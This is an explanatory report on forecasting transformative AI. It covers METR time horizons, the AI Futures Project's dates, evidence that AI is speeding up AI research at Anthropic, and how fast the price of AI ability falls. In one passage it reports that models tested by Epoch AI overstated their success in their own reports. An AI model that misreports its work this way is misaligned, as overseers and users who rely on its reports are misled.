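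A plain extrapolation would still have given a later date than Kokotajlo's. The best 80% horizon in mid-April was 1.5 hours, and reaching a 2,000-hour year from there takes 10.4 doublings. At four months each, they would take until the autumn of 2029. The model gives mid-2028 because it allows the doublings to get shorter as AI improves. People strongly disagree about how much shorter, and the group names this as the other main weakness of forecasting from horizons.

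The August change was smaller and came with the new methods. The ranges were wide, especially on the late side. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's 90% date was October 2070. Lifland adds time for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data, and has some grounds for doing so. An earlier version of the model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone, but Lifland chose 2030 and now thinks that date looks closer to the truth. For similar reasons, Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of arrival by January 2030 to 60%.

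The group brought its dates forward again in November, after new evidence about AI's contribution to AI research.

### The uplift forecast worked through

The uplift method has a simple version that anyone can check by hand. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus one. If it doubles at a steady rate, the wait for the Automated Coder is

months = *D* × log2((target − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

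where *D* is the doubling time in months. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log2(19), or about 4.25 doublings, which is 21 months and leads to May 2028.

The target has the least effect on the forecast date. It is 32 in the full model rather than 20, which would add less than four months. Changes to the other two numbers can move the date by years.

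| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | April 2030 | July 2032 |
| 1.2 | May 2029 | January 2031 |
| 2 | May 2028 | June 2029 |
| 4 | September 2027 | May 2028 |

Published evidence covers this range of starting points. A METR study of software developers found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 Anthropic survey, the company's staff put the figure at 4. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 reflects his judgement about how far to trust each source. Starting from 1.2 instead of 1.04 makes uplift minus one five times as large (0.2 instead of 0.04) and changes the date by almost a year.

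People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. Lifland and colleagues accept that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that a steady bias would matter much less for the growth rate. Staff estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The group raises this doubling time to 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos Preview was ahead of the usual trend, and Kokotajlo raises it to 5 to give weight to colleagues who think growth is slower. But the bias would not be steady if staff grew more enthusiastic as the models improved, which is quite likely given how much the models improved that year.

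A later measurement that doesn't rely on opinion gives some support to the five-month figure. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5. Each had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The two models came out about four months apart. If the same ratio held for coding in general, uplift minus one would have grown by a factor of at least 1.8 in that time, whatever its starting value, and so would be doubling in under five months. However, this was a pilot with a single task, on which progress is unusually easy to measure. It also compared one AI with another, so it doesn't help to choose between the rows of the table.

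### AI 2027 against events

The AI Futures Project has also tested its thinking by grading its own scenario, AI 2027. The scenario, published in April 2025, described AI taking over coding at the start of 2027 and becoming superintelligent, far better than the best people at every cognitive task, by the end of that year. Readers often took the year in the title as the group's central forecast. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the writing began in 2024. By publication Kokotajlo's median had moved later, but the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, and redating the story would have taken a lot of work.

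Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared each numerical forecast with what happened and calculated how fast reality was moving relative to the scenario. In February 2026 the overall answer was about 65%. Results varied a good deal:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, they had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%.
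- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the model's central path, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the group had published, which contained an error.

Uplift was also behind schedule, mainly because the authors now think AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had believed. They judged most of the scenario's predictions for 2025 to be on schedule, including its predictions that agents would change programming and that personal assistants would struggle to find users.

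The August update raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures the group included and how it averaged them. The group found more errors in the scenario's account of mid-2026. For example, as far as it could tell, China had not merged its AI projects into a single national effort.

The scenario put automated coding about 21 months after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, it would take 28 months and arrive in the summer of 2027. At 60%, it would take 35 months and arrive in early 2028. Kokotajlo counts this as further support for an early date, but the support is weak because an average of revenue, test scores and chip purchases has no obvious connection with when a company could do without its engineers. The scenario's fastest changes also lie ahead, so events could match its slow opening quite closely and then fail to speed up.

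### From test tasks to jobs

The METR graph is widely shared as evidence that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* disputes this reading, and so does METR. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and answers that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. The people METR times also start with no knowledge of the project, so a task that takes a new contractor eight hours could take an experienced employee much less. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when someone judges the work as a whole.

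The November tasks were partly an attempt to deal with this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new tests of AI ability. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Most professionals couldn't design a test that METR would want to use either, since this is specialist work, but Epoch AI saw a similar weakness in ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index failed to meet the standard it sets for employees.

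Forecasters who extrapolate from time horizons can answer that messy work shortens the horizons without slowing their growth. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting levels. If horizons on real work were 33 times shorter than on METR's tasks, about five more doublings would make up the difference, which would take a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling.

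The figure of 33 comes from the technology writer Ramez Naam, who doesn't accept that the slopes are the same. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses AI success rates on work inside two AI companies, taken from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and a Google document. Extrapolations from METR's graph give the same models 80% horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models in September, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate works out at about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continued, the gap would keep widening and the extrapolated dates would be wrong by much more than a year and a half.

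Naam discusses the objection that some of the work people give to AI is impossible, which could make an 80% horizon much shorter. If 15% of tasks at every length were impossible, an AI would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall, and on the curve used earlier its 80% horizon would be about a fifth as long. If 20% were impossible, no task would be short enough for it to reach 80%. METR removes faulty tasks from its set, while a company's records of everyday use presumably include many, so this difference may explain part of the gap. A constant share of impossible tasks would not change the growth rate, though. To explain the slow growth at OpenAI, the share would have to have risen, as it might have if staff gave the better models more ambitious work.

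## How AI that speeds up AI research changes the forecasts

A trend line is a good guide only while the causes of the trend stay equally strong. They may not if AI takes over more of the research that improves AI. Suppose a milestone is four years away at the old pace of progress. If the pace has doubled and stays there, the wait drops to two years. If the pace keeps rising, doubling every year, the wait is about 15 months. If it returns to normal after one fast year, the wait is three years. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much AI speeds up AI research now and whether that effect will build on itself.

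### The loop and what could stop it

AI companies improve their models by training them with more compute and by finding methods that get more out of the same compute. To find a method, a researcher thinks of a change to how a model learns, writes code to try it, runs the experiment on a small model and interprets the result. If AI writes the code in an hour rather than two days, the researcher can try more ideas in a month and find more that work. The next model is then better or arrives sooner. It can do more of the research itself, such as fixing failed runs or proposing the next experiment, so the model after that gains even more.

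The feedback loop can also weaken. Researchers find the easiest ideas first, and each gain comes only once. After they have removed duplicated text from training data, for instance, they can't get that improvement again. Experiments also need chips, and having ten times as many ideas doesn't provide ten times as many chips to test them on. If AI can't do some essential part of the research, the rest has to wait while people do that part at their usual speed.

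Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether progress would keep accelerating at a company that never added another chip or researcher. The model's central equation is

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

where *A* is the level of AI technology, *R* is the amount of research under way and *δ* is a constant. A *λ* below 1 means that people and AIs working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work, and a higher *β* means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. The loop comes from the fact that *R* itself depends on *A*. Better technology raises both efficiency, the amount of research that each chip can do, and capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

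Progress in only efficiency or only capability isn't enough. A company whose AI became more efficient but no more capable would have more and more AI workers, but none of them could do the tasks that AI couldn't already do. Tadepalli's estimate of how easily research tasks can substitute for one another implies that unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks would raise research output at most about sixfold. If AI became more capable but no more efficient, the company would have to spread the same AI labour over more tasks.

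Tadepalli estimates a return, *r*, for each. If the return on efficiency is 1, doubling the total research done so far doubles the research a chip can do, which is just enough to offset ideas becoming harder to find. In the long run, the outcome depends on the lower of the two returns, and each doubling of total research multiplies the rate of progress by 2^(*r* − 1).

The return on capability is estimated at 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The return on efficiency is estimated at 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, each doubling of research would make progress 5% faster. At 0.45 it would make progress about a third slower, and at 2.52 nearly three times as fast. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. That share was zero in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved most slowly and 85% in the fifth where it improved fastest. Published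 estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ tenfold.

Tadepalli's model includes the compute needed to run AI researchers but leaves out the compute needed for their experiments, which probably makes the loop look stronger than it is. But real companies keep buying chips and hiring people, so their progress could speed up for a while even if the loop alone couldn't sustain the acceleration.

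### Faster staff and faster progress

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why making a company's researchers 1.7 times as productive would speed up its progress by much less than 1.7 times. Part of the progress comes from training with more compute, and compute doesn't grow faster when researchers write code faster. Finding better methods takes chips for experiments as well as people. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so staff who work four times as fast would find better methods only twice as fast.

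If staff work *u* times as fast, and better methods accounted for a share *s* of past progress, overall progress becomes

1 + *s* × (√*u* − 1)

times as fast. Cotra's figures imply that *s* is between a half and two-thirds.

| Speed of staff | Speed of finding better methods | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 1.15 to 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 to 1.7 times |
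| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.1 to 2.4 times |

To make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, staff would have to work four to six times as fast. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress would at first require them to work four to nine times as fast. The speedup in their work would then have to keep growing to hold that pace, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra's rough guess is that staff at a company that has kept up a doubled pace for several months would be working ten times as fast.

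Anthropic employees report gains of about that size. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal polls in October 2026 in which they said, on average, that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. They voted with emoji, and METR treated the answers as very loose evidence.

Other estimates are lower. In a survey on AI tools that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. From this, Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents alone made the company's researchers more than twice as productive, though Kwa's colleagues at METR dispute the conclusion. By the formula above, a twofold uplift would speed up progress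 by only 21–28%.

In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that a fourfold productivity gain would mean Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and having technical staff who worked four times as fast without it, including in meetings. The author thought such a gain very unlikely at the time. For AI to have doubled Anthropic's progress by October, staff would need to have reached at least a fourfold gain within six months.

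### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence of AI speeding up AI research comes from inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff studied the company's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the company's progress on well-specified tasks at about twice its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team agreed with this estimate.

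The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR included models Anthropic had never released, and dated them from when most employees could use them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
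| Anthropic's index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement of Anthropic | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) |

Brinsa points out that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes mainly from different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Since a point on the index has no meaning by itself, the benchmark scores alone can't rule out a very small acceleration.

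METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the later rise look too steep, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Other developers may also have sped up less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The newest unreleased models make that reading harder to believe and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

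The choice of starting period also matters. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought both a one-off jump in scores and a faster rate of improvement. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, in the middle of METR's earlier period. Progress over a period that included non-reasoning models would look slow next to a year of reasoning models alone, even if AI had contributed nothing to the research. The one-off jump has the opposite effect, because it raises the pace measured in the earlier period.

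METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up by October, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI, so the 80% estimate is much less certain than the finding that progress had sped up.

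Outsiders can't check how METR chose between these explanations. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The company told METR that this information could help other developers go faster. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR found no bottleneck holding Anthropic back, but readers can't see the reasons for that judgement.

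Anthropic's published estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research was lower than METR's, even though the company was about to sell shares to the public and might have wanted investors to believe that its research was accelerating. In August it said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two in a private version of the same report, and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. One member of its team had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

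Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already passed the company's early warning threshold.

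### From a doubled pace to 2027

Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times its historical level, which is roughly 80% of a doubling if the causes multiply (2^0.8). Even in the group's most aggressive August forecast, the chance of an effect that large by November was less than 4%. By the new estimate, Anthropic was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although events had been behind the scenario on most of the group's other measures.

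Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. The group then tried several ways of estimating the date.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
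| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of the feedback loop | 2027, if the loop sustains itself |
| Simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of these methods assume no further acceleration from automation. The first, for example, extends the recent pace in a straight line. The group's 2027 dates therefore require the fast pace to last and AI to be fairly close to the goal already, but they don't require a runaway loop in which AI keeps speeding up its own development.

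The simulations add the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The group kept its existing model of an AI company and discarded every run in which AI's effect in November 2026 didn't match METR's estimate. In the typical remaining run, AI was already as good as a median human researcher at choosing experiments by September 2026. When the group also required AI to have sped up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May, the forecast dates moved later because the remaining runs had slower growth.

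Discarding the runs that disagree with the measurement assumes that the model's settings were wrong. The model had given the acceleration less than a 4% chance, but the measurement was uncertain and could be wrong instead. METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall pace of 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that speedup, its effect would be about 1.2 times, which is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, as Mowshowitz reports. A forecaster who allowed for this smaller effect would move the date forward by less. Lifland and colleagues looked into why their model had missed the acceleration and say they reached no strong conclusions.

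The six methods also overlap, since several use Anthropic's data or METR's estimate. The group admits that the staff reports may be too optimistic. The methods' rough agreement on 2027 is therefore weaker evidence for that date than agreement among six independent estimates would be.

After weighing everything, all of the group's forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. AI's speeding up of AI research matters more for this later milestone, because a company with a Superhuman AI Researcher could put very large numbers of copies to work on the remaining problems. Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, would bring superintelligence within a year.

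### Can AI do the research by itself?

METR's assessment is mostly about AI that helps people, whereas a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to replace them. METR understood that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

Forecasters disagree about how much AI's ability to do research would speed up AI progress. In a small pilot survey in 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely progress was to triple in speed before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When asked to suppose that AI had outdone people at month-long,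 open-ended research projects, the superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%, while the experts barely changed theirs.

Epoch AI tested whether AI models could invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published that method too recently for the models to have seen it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the models' best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. The models' reports also overstated their success, so a company that relied on these reports would have needed people to check them.

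Epoch AI also tried to automate its own jobs that month. It gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet replace its staff (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

These findings are compatible with a large speed-up, because a team can try many more ideas if AI does the engineering while people choose the questions and judge the answers. The findings are harder to reconcile with a Superhuman AI Researcher in early 2027, because AI would also have to take over the search for new methods, at which the models did badly. In Tadepalli's terms, tasks of that kind would cap research output no matter how many copies of the AI a company could run.

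One research problem and 11 office tasks are too few to settle the matter, though. The standard for the research problem was also demanding, because a published method is one that worked out of many that people tried. Most researchers given the same problem and budget might not have matched it either. AI could therefore have chosen experiments as well as a median researcher in September, as the AI Futures Project assumed in its simulations, even though the models fell far short of the published method. To test that assumption, someone would have to give ordinary researchers the same problem, chips and time.

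### If nobody slows down

In giving their dates, Lifland and colleagues assume, but don't predict, that nobody will substantially and deliberately slow development. They want the industry to pause and governments then to reach an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. Dario Amodei had called in September for companies to improve their models more slowly.

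An unconditional forecast must also account for the chance of a slowdown. If there were a 30% chance of one large enough to rule out Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, the group's 35–65% would become roughly 25–46%. Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development makes the conditional date earlier, but it also gives companies and governments a stronger reason to intervene, so the unconditional date should move by less.

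A slowdown at Anthropic alone would matter less than the figures for the company suggest, because the date would then depend on how quickly its competitors were moving. METR had no comparable access to those competitors' internal data. An industry-wide pause could delay the milestones for as long as it lasted. But a delay of a year or two would still leave these forecasts far earlier than the expert panel's median of 2050, unless the feedback loop also weakened or AI failed to learn the parts of research it still does badly.

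## How fast the price of a given level of AI ability falls

A Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive in 2027 and still cost too much for anyone outside an AI company to use. How soon other employers could afford the same ability depends on how fast its price falls. Published estimates of that rate range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, largely because researchers track different prices.

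### Three prices that move differently

The list price is what a developer charges per million tokens. The price of a fixed ability is the least a buyer can pay, using any model, to reach a certain score on a test. The price of the best model is the cost of running the most capable commercially available model on the same test.

Suppose this year's best model answers half the questions in a science exam correctly. It uses 1,000 tokens per question, and its developer charges $20 per million tokens. A year later, a small model gets the same score using the same number of tokens, at $2 per million. The new best model gets 80% by reasoning for 20,000 tokens per question, at $15 per million.

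| | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| List price of the best model, per million tokens | $20 | $15 |
| Cheapest way to score 50%, per question | 2 cents | 0.2 cents |
| Best model, per question | 2 cents | 30 cents |

The new best model costs 15 times as much to run as the old one, although its list price is lower and the price of a 50% score has fallen tenfold.

Actual prices have followed this pattern. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens at its release in March 2023, assuming three input tokens for every output token. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $16 on the same basis, so the list price of a leading model has little more than halved. Yet *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of running the record-holding model on tests of science, mathematics and programming rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because newer models are larger and reason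 at greater length. With spending held constant, scores on the science test improved only about half as fast.

Human-level AI will presumably be the best model on sale when it first appears, so the rising cost of the best models could make it very expensive at first.

### The cheapest way to reach a given score

In 2025 Epoch AI studied how token prices fell on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, it took a well-known model's score, listed the successively cheaper models that later reached that score, and fitted a trend to their prices. For example, GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In December 2024 Microsoft's small Phi 4 model scored 53% at 12 cents per million tokens, about a three-hundredth of GPT-4's price. On the trend fitted to the six models in the GPQA Diamond list, the price fell 40-fold each year.

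Across all the scores in the study, the price fell by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The fastest fall was in the price of matching GPT-4o on the same exam, which dropped from $7.50 to 12 cents across four models in seven months. That is a 62-fold fall, and extrapolating the trend to a full year gives roughly 900-fold. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest falls were the most recent and might not persist.

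Token prices also leave out how many tokens a model uses to reach an answer. Gundlach and colleagues therefore multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by its price at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

log(cost) = *a* + *b* × logit(score) + *c* × *t*

where *t* is time and *c* gives the yearly change in cost for an unchanged score. The logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), allows for the fact that scores can't go above 100%. In their main analysis they left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, since a careful buyer would have no reason to choose it.

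The cost of achieving a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs, the estimate was 4.7-fold a year, but it rested on only 13 data points and its interval of 0.7 to 32 included no fall at all. This uncertainty is unfortunate because fixing bugs is much closer to paid work than answering exam questions.

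The newest estimate is higher. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The cost fell most slowly for games, at 7- to 10-fold a year, and fastest for mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 0.04 cents, a fall of more than 80-fold a year, which is much faster than is typical.

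Prices seem to fall that steeply only for new abilities. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Gundlach and colleagues find a similar contrast between strong and weak models in the same period. The price of scores in the highest band on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the price of scores in the lowest band fell 1.7-fold a year.

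### Prices across the whole market

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found much lower rates of decline by sorting models into price tiers. Prices of economy models, which cost less than 50 cents per million input tokens, halved every 1.10 years, or fell by a factor of about 1.9 a year. Prices of mid-tier models, which cost between 50 cents and $5, halved every 1.55 years, or fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

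These figures are consistent with a fall of 5- to 10-fold, because the ability of the models in a price tier changes over time. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in March 2023. In February 2025 Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was better on most benchmarks, cost 10 cents. The price of GPT-4's abilities therefore fell 300-fold in under two years, but neither tier's trend records that fall, because GPT-4 was in the flagship tier and Gemini 2.0 Flash was in the economy tier. Economy models also got much better as they got cheaper, and a half-life measures only the fall in price.

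Du found no real trend for flagships, the models above $5. The date explained 3% of the variation in their prices, because developers kept launching more expensive reasoning models. It explained only 19% for economy models, so an individual model's price may not follow the 1.10-year curve.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tried to track AI prices across the market while adjusting for quality, as statistical agencies do for computers. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices and used benchmark scores to put the models on a single scale of ability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price of any given model fell by about 7% a year. Developers seldom cut the price of an existing model and instead launched a better one at a similar price. Adjusted for ability, prices fell 40% a year, or 1.7-fold (95% interval 10% to 59%). The data did not establish a fall in the price of a completed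 task.

| Study | What it followed | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Token price of matching a given score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given score, April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Cost of a given score, past three years | 13-fold |
| Du | Token price within a price tier, 2020 to 2026 | 1.9-fold (economy), 1.6-fold (mid-tier) |
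| Zhu | List prices adjusted for ability, January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

The two approaches differ most in 2026. Zhu's index did not fall from January to July, but CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* calculates that the lowest cost of reaching one level of ability fell from $1.22 to 2.2 cents per task between February and August. These findings can both be true, because Zhu's index includes many models that a buyer concerned only with price would not choose. But this can't be the whole explanation, since even the cheapest models at each level in Zhu's data fell in price more slowly than the fixed-score studies found. A firm that switches to the cheapest adequate model every few months will see its prices fall at close to the faster rate, while a firm tied to one supplier may see very little decline.

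The price of the cheapest adequate model matters more than the market average in determining when AI becomes cheaper than human labour. The faster rates of price decline are therefore the relevant ones, provided that a model with the required score can do the work.

### Chips, algorithms and competition

The price falls mainly because chips do more computation per dollar, better methods let a model reach the same score with less computation, and competition forces sellers to accept smaller margins.

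Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, though it barely changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures are for new chips, so a data centre with older ones benefits only as its owner replaces them.

Separating better methods from thinner margins is hard because developers publish neither their costs nor their margins. Gundlach and colleagues get around this by using open-weight models, whose prices should already be close to the cost of chip time. Shrinking margins are therefore unlikely to explain a fall in the price of a given score among these models. Dividing that fall by the improvement in chips leaves the part due to algorithms. Dividing the fall among all models by the fall among open-weight ones gives a rough measure of the effect of competition.

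| | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall, all models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Yearly fall, open-weight models | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Part due to chips | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Part due to algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Part due to competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |

The parts multiply to give the total. Using Epoch AI's newer figure for chips would lower the algorithmic part only slightly, to 3.1-fold. Tadepalli notes that the algorithmic part is also close to the rate at which better algorithms have cut the compute needed for training, which makes a threefold gain easier to believe.

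"Algorithms" is a broad label here that includes better training data and distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. It also includes mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token. According to Du, the V3 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, which cuts the computation 18-fold.

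The threefold figure describes the models that offered the most ability for their price. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 1.2-fold a year, less than better chips alone should have lowered it. Many developers were presumably pursuing speed or other abilities, but a buyer can't count on a threefold yearly gain from just any open model.

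Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that worldwide capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while the raw computing power behind it grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Better software for serving models and chips with faster memory probably account for part of this gain.

Competition lowers prices most when a rival first matches an expensive ability. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost $15 per million input tokens, and in early 2025 DeepSeek offered its reasoning model, R1, for 55 cents. Du infers that the high price of reasoning had reflected market power rather than cost. Du also finds that prices began to fall faster in May 2024, when DeepSeek entered the market at 14 cents and OpenAI launched GPT-4o at a sixth of GPT-4's price. But competition can remove a profit margin only once.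 Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that investors have covered large losses at AI companies, so part of the fall may be a subsidy, with some sellers pricing below cost.

### A billion-dollar workload after ten years

Genewein and colleagues project only the cost of computation and leave out competition. They multiply a 1.5-fold yearly gain from chips by a threefold yearly gain from algorithms and round the result, 4.5, down to 4. With costs falling fourfold each year, their $1 billion workload would cost about $244,000 after six years and about $954 after ten.

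Small differences in the yearly rate compound into enormous differences in the final cost.

| Yearly fall | After six years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (chips alone) | $88 million | $17 million |
| 1.7-fold (Zhu's index) | $47 million | $6 million |
| 4-fold for five years, then chips alone | $651,000 | $129,000 |
| 4-fold | $244,000 | $954 |
| 13-fold | $207 | Less than a cent |

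Nobody should take the bottom row seriously. It does show how little a rate measured over three years can reveal about the next ten.

The most direct evidence against a constant rate is the slowdown that Roodman and Bye found, in which the price of an ability falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the fast early fall came mainly from companies losing their premium, the rate might settle near the fourfold rate at which costs decline, and the projection would hold. But the rate might also keep slowing. If its logarithm kept shrinking by the same proportion every two years, the total fall would level off at about 4,400-fold, and an ability that cost $1 billion when new would still cost about $240,000 ten years later.

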